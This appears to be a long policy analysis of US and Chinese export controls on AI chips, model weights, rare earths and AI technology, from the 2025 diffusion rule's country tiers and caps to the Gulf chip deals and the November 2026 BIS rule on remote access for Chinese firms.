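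The package also had a 50 per cent rule. Officials would by default refuse any buyer on China's control or watch lists and any subsidiary at least half owned by one, as White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* explains. The United States had introduced a similar rule for subsidiaries ten days earlier, and a ministry spokesman presented the Chinese measures partly as a response to it.

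Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the October measures for a year, and BIS suspended its rule on subsidiaries until 9 November 2026, according to Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025). On that day China extended its suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China still requires the licences it introduced in April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

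In December 2024 China issued another rule, this one naming the United States. It generally banned exports there of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. China has suspended this ban until 27 January 2027, but according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a separate ban on supplying American military users remains in force.

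These suspensions make it hard to see the controls only as protection against military use, because the metals are just as useful in missiles during trade talks. In October 2026 a ministry spokesman said that China was ready to keep helping with rare-earth licences for Europe and hoped Europe would reciprocate by resolving licensing cases that involved Chinese buyers. Washington's suspension of its own rule is open to the same criticism, because a deal does not make a blacklisted company's subsidiary any safer to supply.

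### Who is exempt from China's AI draft

In October 2026 China proposed controls on technology in which its companies compete directly with American ones. The draft would add 40 technologies to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, anyone selling or licensing the listed technology abroad must register the deal first. Foreign takeovers of companies that own the technology also require registration.

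The case of Manus helps explain the clause about ownership. The company, which developed a popular AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August 2026 Manus said it was independent again. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese news magazine, 荣 (2026) credits the case with pushing Beijing towards formal rules.

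According to the article, a large model's core technology is restricted if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the model has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The United States used the same training threshold in its January 2025 rule on model weights. The third condition is unusual because it depends on China's competitive position instead of a fixed level of danger, so a model could stop meeting it without becoming any less capable.

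The exemptions are broad:

- The controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten but escapes because its weights are public, whereas Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 does not.
- Foreigners may go on using restricted models through apps, websites and paid connections to Chinese servers, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports.
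- Chinese companies get automatic licences for computing centres that they build and run abroad. The same applies to publishing models openly, having chips made abroad and doing joint research with foreign resources.
- Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization get "more convenience and support" for certain exports, according to the ministry's published answers to reporters.

A Chinese company that wants to put an unreleased restricted model on its own servers in Frankfurt can expect an automatic licence. If a German company wants the same model on its own servers next door, the Chinese developer needs an ordinary licence. The distinction has a security reason, because a German company that controls the servers could copy the weights. But it also gives Chinese cloud companies an advantage over foreign ones, much as the American rule of November 2026 favours American-owned data centres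 in Malaysia.

The preference for members of the AI organization is more openly political. China led its creation, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Brazil among the signatories, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Pakistan and Indonesia. The easier terms apply only to technology needed for members' joint work on training, sharing technology and writing rules. The ministry's answers do not make these terms conditional on how well a member guards the technology it receives.

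### Whether self-exemption follows the technology

At the United Nations, China has spent years asking exporters to lift undue restrictions. Yet its own draft export rules have the features that recipients dislike in Western rules. They were written by the country that holds the technology, they restrict exports without limiting use at home, and they give better terms to domestic companies and friendly states. The draft bans exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI. The ministry fears that terrorists or other non-state groups could use it to attack vital infrastructure, which is a sound reason to control it, but Chinese agencies remain free to use it.

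China's list has also grown in industries where it leads. In a note to its *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the American research centre CSET took the addition of battery-making technology in July 2025 as a sign that China was confident it was the world leader. The 12 solar technologies in the new draft fit the same pattern. The ministry says solar technology has growing uses in space and defence, and Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also speak of preventing core technologies from flowing out. American officials similarly mixed security and leadership when they defended the AI diffusion rule.

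A defender of China could answer that Beijing learned these methods from Washington and would drop them if Washington did. The truce and the timing of the 2025 rare-earth rules support this. The argument is less convincing for the AI draft, which the ministry describes as routine and not aimed at any particular country. The draft also restricts foreign users less than the American chip rules do, since anyone abroad can still pay to use a restricted model. This suits Chinese companies, which are trying to win customers overseas.

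A country's position as a buyer or seller predicts its view of export controls better than its stated principles do. China objects to controls on chips, which it needs, but controls exports of rare earths, which others need from it. The United States controls chip exports and objects to China's controls on rare earths. The cartel argument would explain this, but so would the simpler idea that governments notice the dangers of a technology most clearly when someone else might get it from them.

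However, holding a technology does not by itself win a country an exemption. ASML makes machines that no other company can match, yet the Netherlands accepted limits on selling them that it would probably not have chosen alone. ASML depends on American parts and customers, and the Netherlands depends on American protection. China and the United States can each answer the other's controls by withholding something, which is why they could agree to suspend controls on each other in November 2025 while the Dutch licences stayed in place.

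## What did each tier get under the 2025 AI diffusion rule?

The United States wrote the AI diffusion rule alone, so it did not have to compromise on the wording as members of a supplier club do. The text gives an unusually exact account of what one holder of a technology was willing to sell to allies, to adversaries and to everyone in between. It describes planned limits rather than actual sales. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule.

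### A licence for every destination

BIS already required licences to send advanced chips to China and other countries it considered risky. The new rule extended the requirement to every country, including Britain and Japan, with exceptions for many buyers.

The worldwide requirement applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area. TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

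Two exceptions depended on what the chips were for. Chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres could go anywhere outside the third tier without a licence. This covered ordinary gaming cards, which weakens Nvidia's complaint that the rule reached gaming PCs. Private companies also needed no licence to receive chips for developing, producing or storing products that contained them. A server factory in Mexico could import chips and export finished machines without using up Mexico's allocation, as long as it didn't use the chips to train models.

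### What the three tiers received

| | First tier | Middle tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States and 18 allies | Most of the world | Arms-embargoed states and Macau |
| Advanced chips | No limit | About 1,700 H100s a year per buyer without a licence, and 49,900 per country under licence for 2025–2027 | Presumption of denial |
| Most advanced closed models | No licence for local companies | Presumption of denial for local companies | Presumption of denial |
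| Ways to get more | Not needed | Government assurances or approval of a company | None |

Twelve of the 18 allies were in Europe: Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. A buyer in any of these countries signed one certificate, promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the first tier or rent such companies enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold. A German data centre would therefore have needed American permission to rent a large training cluster to a Polish start-up, even though both countries are in the European Union. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

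For a middle-tier country, BIS would presume approval until the licensed chips reached 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further applications. At 15,832 TPP each, that is about 49,900 H100s, which Harithas prices at roughly $1.25 billion. The limit covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027, although Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in ‘second tier’* (2025) describes it as yearly. Chips that broke down or left the country no longer counted towards it. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and licences generally lapsed after a year, which would have made it hard to reserve part of a country's allocation without buying chips.

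A government could raise its country's allocation to as much as 1.58 billion TPP by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a bargain that went beyond preventing smuggling, in which governments would align their clean energy efforts with the United States as well as their export controls and technology security. The list of governments that had given assurances was still blank when the rule came out, according to the copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

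Every middle-tier country got the same basic allocation, whatever its size. That was one H100 for about every 29,000 people in India and one for every 14 in Luxembourg. An equal allocation is easy to administer, and it makes some sense if the concern is a single large cluster, which is as dangerous in a small country as in a large one. It makes much less sense as an estimate of what hospitals, companies and universities need.

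Small orders did not count against a country's allocation. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a licence. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not raise it by setting up subsidiaries. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. According to the White House, the "overwhelming majority" of orders were this small. But ten unrelated companies that each bought the maximum for three years would together have about 51,000 H100s, more than their country's allocation.

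The rule left existing policy unchanged for the third tier, which included China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Myanmar. Sellers could still ship certain weaker or consumer chips to this tier if they notified BIS at least 25 days ahead and BIS did not object.

### The headquarters test

The rule treated buyers differently depending on both where their ultimate parent company was based and where the chips would be located. The table shows how it treated large orders from companies without special approval.

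| Buyer | Location of the chips | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| German company | Germany | No licence, after a one-time certificate |
| German company | Poland | Licence, with a presumption of approval |
| Polish company | Poland | Licence, with a presumption of approval until Poland's allocation ran out |
| Polish company's subsidiary | Germany | Licence |
| Chinese company's subsidiary | Germany or Poland | Licence, with a presumption of denial |

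The test closed the route through foreign subsidiaries that Chinese companies had been using. But it also applied to companies from the middle tier. A Polish company could not get a German company's terms by building its data centre in Germany, even though the chips would have been subject to German law and enforcement.

The case of the German company in Poland is less clear than the table suggests. BIS's explanation of the rule applied the country cap only to companies from outside the first tier. Yet BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) counts all chips licensed to an unapproved company against the country that hosts them. Taken together, the two documents imply that a German company could have used up Poland's allocation and then kept buying after Polish companies no longer could. The regulation's wording might have prevented this, because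 it also applied the cap to exports "to or within" a middle-tier country, whoever the buyer was. BIS would probably have had to settle the question if it had enforced the rule.

### Two kinds of validated end user

Companies that BIS approved in advance as validated end users did not have to apply for each shipment. Companies from the first tier could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres anywhere outside the third tier. Companies from the first or second tier could apply for national status, which covered one named country, so a company operating in Poland and Brazil needed two approvals.

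Both kinds of company had to meet the same basic security requirements, including a US government standard for protecting sensitive data, yearly checks by outside assessors and background checks on staff. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm that brought guards within 15 minutes.

Other conditions went beyond chip security. Companies had to stop depending on advanced chips and certain network equipment from China and other third-tier countries, and had to prevent the use of their chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance. They also had to follow American restrictions on investing in China, even if they were foreign companies not otherwise bound by those restrictions, such as a Polish cloud company seeking national status.

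National status involved more supervision than universal status. The company had to give BIS a list of its customers and show that it could verify the chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by measuring how quickly they responded to nearby servers. AGORA's copy of the regulation sets a 30-day target for deciding on universal applications but none for national ones. BIS could add requirements to national status depending on the country, but promised not to add any when granting universal status. The regulation is inconsistent about whether national status also required an agreement between the two governments. One paragraph makes it a condition, while another treats it as something Washington might seek.

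The limits on quantity also differed. A company with national status had a fixed allocation in each approved country. That allocation started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose to 5.064 billion (about 320,000) in 2027. For a company with universal status, the limits were shares of its own total computing power.

### A company with a million H100s

An American company with universal status and computing power equal to one million H100s would have had to keep at least 750,000 in the first tier, including at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put the remaining 250,000 in the middle tier, but only across at least four countries, because no one country could hold more than 7 per cent of the company's total, or 70,000.

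Seventy thousand H100s come to about 1.1 billion TPP, 40 per cent more than a middle-tier country's basic allocation, but they would not have counted against it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states this directly for chips sent to companies with universal status. The regulation has the same effect, because BIS counted only licensed chips and these companies needed no licence. Poland could therefore have hosted one such company's 70,000 H100s in addition to 49,900 under its own allocation. Three such companies could have brought in 210,000, more than four times what Polish companies could together import under ordinary licences.

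This would have helped Poland, since its hospitals and businesses could have rented the American chips to run models. But the chips' owners would have set the prices and chosen their customers, and they could not have rented the chips to a Polish developer to train a model above the threshold.

The fixed limits sometimes allowed a local company more chips than the American company. A Polish company with national status could have held about 100,000 H100s in Poland by the end of 2025, compared with the American company's 70,000. By 2027 it could have held 320,000, and an American company would have needed more than 4.5 million H100s worldwide to place that many in Poland. However, the American company needed only one approval for many countries, and its limit rose whenever it built more at home, with no fixed maximum.

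American companies with universal status also had to keep half of their computing power in the United States. Allied companies with the same status had no such requirement for their home countries. A German company, for example, had to keep three quarters of its computing power in the first tier, but did not have to keep any in Germany. The White House presented universal status as a way to expand abroad "while keeping frontier training at home", so the restriction served a government aim that the companies did not necessarily share.

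The limits probably required little immediate change for most of them. Harithas, using SemiAnalysis data, notes that more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters in the first tier. Those are averages, though, and a company with large plans in one country could still reach the 7 per cent limit, as Oracle probably would have in Malaysia. An American company could have applied for national status instead. The 50, 25 and 7 per cent limits applied only to universal status, so such a company would apparently have faced the same fixed allocations as a local one.

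### Why the same cap bought fewer chips each year

Because the rule measured computing power and not chips, a faster chip used up more of a country's allocation. By Harithas's conversion, 790 million TPP would buy:

- 49,901 H100s
- 21,987 B200s, the next generation
- 13,192 GB300s, the generation after that

The small-order exception would similarly shrink from about 1,700 H100s to fewer than 500 GB300s. Harithas expects that number to halve again by 2027, because AI chip performance has doubled about every 1.9 years, and concludes that caps that look generous become more restrictive over time.

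The cap became more restrictive because leading developers were building ever larger clusters while the country allocation stayed the same. The falling number of chips is not by itself evidence of this, because 13,192 GB300s have as much computing power by the rule's measure as 49,901 H100s and fit in fewer machines.

BIS set the limit for a company with national status in a capped country to rise over time, so that it would stay about a year behind the leading clusters.

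| Period | Limit for one company with national status | Country allocation as a share of that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 633 million TPP | 125% |
| End of 2025 | 1,582.5 million TPP | 50% |
| End of 2026 | 4,272.75 million TPP | 18% |
| 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 16% |

In early 2025, everyone in Poland without special approval could together import somewhat more than one approved company could. By 2027, they could import less than a sixth as much as that company. Doubling the country's allocation would have raised the 2027 figure only to 31 per cent of the company's limit. A country that wanted to keep up needed companies with national status, which had to accept American security rules and audits. BIS intended this, and said the country allocations would encourage companies to qualify.

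### The control on closed models

BIS also required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, because limits on chips would achieve little if a foreign buyer could obtain a finished model instead. By default, it would deny licences for companies from outside the first tier.

Under the regulation's counting method, each parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) in a simple network takes two operations when the model processes a piece of data and four more when the model learns from it. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* pieces of data therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. A model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion pieces of data, since 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ is about 10²⁶.

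A developer could try to stay below the threshold by training a large model and then using its answers to teach a smaller one. The regulation therefore required developers to add the operations that produced the training data to the smaller model's total if more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by one other model. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too.

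The threshold could rise but not fall. The control exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If matching that model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, American developers could export any closed model trained with fewer. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. But the exemption also let a Chinese developer lift part of the American control by publishing a good enough model.

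The headquarters test also applied to model weights. An American company could store its weights in its own data centre in Brazil if it met the security standards, but could not normally send them to a Brazilian company. The test also affected staff in the United States, because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. An Indian engineer with a permanent job at an American or French-owned developer in California could work with the weights freely, but would have needed a licence to do so at an Indian company's California office.

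The control also applied to foreign developers who trained their models on chips covered by American law. An Indian company that trained such a model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, or even to another company in Mumbai. It would not have needed a licence to publish them.

The limits on chips did not fully prevent a middle-tier country from training a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and training makes useful work of 40 per cent of them, a single buyer with 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years to reach the threshold, but a country that pooled its whole allocation of 49,900 would need about two months. BIS described the allocation as enough for any model "short of the frontier". It could have added conditions to the licences, but the general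 licensing policy did not forbid pooling. In practice, many buyers would have shared the allocation, and the most advanced models would soon have needed much more computation than the threshold.

### What the United States exempted itself from

All three forms of self-exemption appear in the rule. The most important was the freedom it left to developers in the United States. An American developer in Texas could buy a million H100s and train a model of any size without asking BIS, while a Polish developer in Poland faced a cap on the chips and, if the model was large enough, a control on the weights. The risks cited for powerful models included theft and misuse, which can also happen in Texas, though American police and courts can deal with them more easily there.

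The rule exempted 18 allies, its version of the easier trade that supplier clubs allow between members. This was a bigger privilege than membership in the nuclear or missile clubs brings, but less secure, because Washington could take an ally off the list by amending its own regulation.

The closest equivalents to waivers were the doubled allocations for particular governments and national status for particular companies. National status was fairer than India's nuclear waiver in one respect, because BIS published most of the conditions in advance and companies from any middle-tier country could apply. The doubled allocations were more like India's waiver, because each government had to negotiate assurances with Washington.

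The rule limited American companies abroad. Those with universal status had to report their chips twice a year and give BIS 180 days' notice before supplying a data centre in a new location. They also needed permission to train a model above the threshold in a middle-tier country, even in their own buildings. None of these limits restricted the American government or its use of AI.

One clause did tie foreign restrictions to domestic ones. Companies with validated status could let customers use advanced models online and could rent out computing power for running models. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, BIS would prohibit these services only if it put "equivalent restrictions" on computing resources in the United States. This commitment covered the use of finished models but not training.

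### Why Poland, Portugal, Israel and Switzerland were in the middle tier

BIS and a senior official cited by Taiwan News said countries were placed in the first tier because they protected technology well and had a suitable technology "ecosystem". BIS did not publish its assessment of any country, so outsiders could only guess how it had applied these criteria.

Harithas suggests that Washington wanted partners whose resale controls and enforcement standards matched its own, and that it saw parts of Eastern Europe as diversion risks. That might explain why Poland, which borders Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, was left out of the first tier. But Finland, which has a much longer border with Russia, was in the first tier. The PISM (2025) commentary, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, calls the classification unclear. A longer version, PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export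 Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, expected only minor short-term effects on Poland.

Portugal's place in the middle tier is harder to explain by smuggling risk. It belongs to all five supplier clubs and applies the same EU control list as Spain, which was in the first tier. The analyst Antonia Hmaidi told Euronews (2025) that Washington's choice of European countries was "baffling", but that some might have been left out of the first tier because their AI industries were less advanced. She said Portugal would not be buying big data centres yet, but might in five years. A small AI industry should also have put New Zealand in the middle tier, but it was in the first. Unlike Portugal, New Zealand shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes partnership.

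Israel, by contrast, has a strong technology industry. Tom's Hardware's *New export regs may see Israel requiring a license* points out that Israeli buyers might need a licence for Intel's Gaudi 3, an AI chip developed in Israel. Israel belongs to none of the five clubs, which could count against its export controls, but Taiwan's political status keeps it out of them too. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, which gave Washington a strong reason to put it in the top tier. Even in the middle tier, the exception for manufacturing would have let Taiwanese factories keep working.

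Harithas points to Switzerland's long tradition of neutrality as a reason it was left out of the first tier. Ireland is also neutral but was in the first tier. Several large American technology companies have their European headquarters and data centres there.

BIS may have had evidence about enforcement in these countries that it could not publish. On the public record, closeness or usefulness to Washington explains the first-tier status of New Zealand, Taiwan and perhaps Ireland better than their export controls do. It doesn't explain why Poland, one of the closest American allies in Europe, was left out of that tier. *Trump Should Support European AI Allies*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argued for moving Poland and the Baltic states into the first tier, partly to strengthen alliances and direct allied defence spending. That would have made first-tier status a reward for being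 a good ally, whether or not a country had improved its export controls.

A country that gave Washington assurances would have gone on a separate list, where its allocation could double but would still be capped. It would have remained outside the first tier.

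## Did ending the tiers end the unequal treatment?

Poland, Portugal and Switzerland left the middle tier without having to improve anything when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Companies there could then buy as many chips as they could afford, so the unequal treatment ended for these countries. For others, Washington replaced published limits with negotiations, and in November 2026 it imposed licence requirements on five countries that had not needed licences since the 2025 announcement.

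### What stayed in force

BIS promised a new system in May 2025 but did not decide what it would contain. The diffusion rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some parts restated older rules.

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even one in Singapore or Germany. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that dropping the diffusion rule made this requirement ambiguous. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the requirement applied wherever the subsidiary was.

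BIS had also required licences since 2023 for advanced chips going to the Gulf states, Egypt, Vietnam and several other countries, and it kept that requirement after the tiers ended. Those countries' governments and companies had no published allocation to rely on, so they had to make their own arrangements with Washington.

### The Gulf deals

The Gulf monarchies did this most successfully. Two days after BIS dropped the diffusion rule, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi to announce a planned five-gigawatt AI campus there. The United Arab Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to align its security rules with American ones. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the country could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth of the chips would go to G42, the Emirati company that had given up its Chinese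 investments, and the rest would go to American companies operating in the country.

The licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Each approval covered more than two and a half times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a whole middle-tier country under licence over three years.

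Supporters of individual review can cite G42 as a success because the company changed its conduct, officials tailored conditions to it, and it then received more chips than a general cap would have allowed. But the Emirati promise to invest in American data centres has no bearing on whether chips leak to China. A poorer country could guard its chips equally well but be unable to offer such investment.

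Such deals also raise suspicions that are hard to settle. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that an investment firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who also chairs G42, had agreed to use $2 billion of a digital currency issued by a company part-owned by the Trump family. The currency deal was announced two weeks before the chip agreement. The newspaper found no evidence that one deal was a condition of the other, and the White House denied any connection. Without a published standard for how many chips the Emirates should get, outsiders can't check whether officials would have offered another country the same terms.

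### Promoting exports to chosen partners

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, including chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The government chooses which packages to support and can offer loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The companies must still obey export controls, including any licence requirements.

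The program reflects the exporters' view that the United States gains more by selling than by rationing. But because officials decide which packages to support, they also decide which foreign buyers get a subsidised offer, and a country can lose out without being refused a licence.

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a group of governments that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Its signatories include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed in early 2026. The group's declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, in which signatories pledge to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, reduce their dependence on suppliers that might coerce them, and coordinate investment. It contains no control list, no-undercut rule or promise to supply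 anyone with chips.

Five of those nine countries (Israel, Singapore, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India) had been in the middle tier. Washington had therefore changed its view of who counted as a close partner, or at least of which partners it needed. But signing did not protect a country from export controls. Singapore signed at the start, and eleven months later BIS listed it as a diversion risk. It lost its licence-free access despite being a partner with a strong legal system, which counts against the idea that Washington simply exempts its friends.

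### Chips for China, at a price

The diffusion rule had kept China under a presumption of denial. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has the same total processing performance as the H100, but more and faster memory.

BIS put the change into effect on 15 January 2026, moving the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to case-by-case review for China and Macau. The seller must show that the sales won't leave American customers short, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. Nvidia's newer chips stayed under the presumption of denial.

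The government collects its share through a tariff. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the easier review appears to be tied to chips on which a 25 per cent tariff was paid when they entered the United States. Chips made in Taiwan are therefore shipped to the United States and taxed there before going on to China. This route has a legal advantage, because American law forbids fees for export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

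If American customers bought a million H200s, the volume limit would allow up to 500,000 to be sold to China, ten times the number of H100s that the diffusion rule would have allowed Portugal under licence over three years. Although Portugal no longer faces any cap and Chinese buyers still need a licence, the comparison shows how quickly a classification that officials justified on national security grounds could change.

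The security argument for the January policy is that selling older chips may keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology while the best chips stay out of reach. The laboratory tests and supply conditions also serve identifiable purposes. But the 25 per cent payment is hard to defend as a security measure, because it doesn't make an H200 any less useful to the Chinese military.

Meanwhile, officials were drafting a worldwide replacement for the tiers. According to press reports, it would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere, with conditions that depended on the size of the order. Small orders would have faced a light check. For the largest orders, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026.

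Sorting buyers by the size of their order would have been fairer than sorting them by country, because a large cluster is more dangerous than a small one in any country. Requiring investment would have made the system somewhat less fair, since it favours rich governments. But under the draft, every government would at least have known the terms in advance, whereas the Emirates had to negotiate theirs.

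### The November 2026 rule

BIS filed its next rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. In August, Tom's Hardware had described the plan as a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. The final version removed the three tiers from the regulations but kept the principle of treating companies according to where they are headquartered.

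The Commerce Department used its powers under the 2018 export control law to issue the rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but exporters must comply in the meantime. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

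The department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and Trump was leaving for a meeting with President Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings. The rule may still be a sensible response to diversion, but its timing suggests that security was not the only consideration.

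Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Officials will review applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

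Under the American exclusion, no licence is necessary if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the required reports are filed. Stan says the reports are monthly, and Morrison Foerster says whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file them. A company headquartered in Britain, Japan or any other allied country doesn't qualify. In these five countries, the exclusion is therefore narrower than the diffusion rule's approval for companies from the first tier, which also covered allied companies.

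**Data centres serving Chinese companies.** The other main control applies worldwide. Sellers need a licence if they know that a data centre abroad will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. Officials again decide case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

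For this calculation, BIS adds together sites that share work over a network. Suppose an operator rents Chinese customers 300 H100s at each of three sites. If the sites work as one system, their 900 H100s count as about 14.2 million TPP, which is over the limit. Otherwise, each site is counted separately and is below the limit. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

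Until then, renting computing power had been a legal way around the controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia chips could therefore use the same chips in Malaysia over the internet. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an American agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies did this, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

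The limit is low for a rule meant to stop the training of advanced models. At 40 per cent efficiency, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for controlling a model. But a higher limit would be easier to evade by splitting work among unconnected operators, and BIS also wants to restrict running advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them.

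The control does not cover data centres inside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer would bring a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, under the new control, but not one in Virginia. American officials can inspect the Virginia site more easily and cut off its customer faster. But the Chinese developer gets the same computing power from either site, so the danger BIS cites is much the same.

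The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in the five countries to have advanced chips made. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for AI data centres unless it can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to show this when the designer or its parent company comes from a place where AI chips need a licence. A Singaporean designer may therefore face more checks at a Taiwanese factory than a Polish designer with the same product.

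Counting these changes, the treatment of ordinary buyers has shifted as follows:

| Buyer and location | Under the diffusion rule, if BIS had enforced it | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No limit, after a certificate | No licence |
| Polish company in Poland | Country cap on large orders | No licence |
| Emirati company at home | Country cap on large orders | Licence |
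| Malaysian company at home | Country cap on large orders | Licence, case by case |
| American company in Malaysia | Advance approval, with a 7 per cent limit | No licence if the reports are filed |
| Chinese company in China, buying H200s | Presumption of denial | Case-by-case review |

The Malaysian and Chinese companies now officially start from the same position when they seek H200s. The Chinese company faces more conditions, and only the Malaysian one has a chance of buying Nvidia's newest chips. But Malaysia is not under an arms embargo, and a year earlier its companies needed no licence.

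### Two data centres in Malaysia

Two hypothetical companies each run a data centre in Johor and want 20,000 H100s. The buildings, guards and customers are the same, but one company is headquartered in Seattle and the other in Kuala Lumpur.

| | American-owned | Malaysian-owned |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the 20,000 chips | No licence, but regular reports | Licence, case by case |
| Renting 5,000 chips to Malaysian companies | No licence under the data-centre control | No licence under the data-centre control |
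| Renting 5,000 chips to a Chinese company | Licence | Licence |

Officials can take more than 90 days to consider the Malaysian company's application, and in that time the American company can install its chips and sign up customers. The Malaysian company also has to persuade a bank to lend money for a building that may not get any chips.

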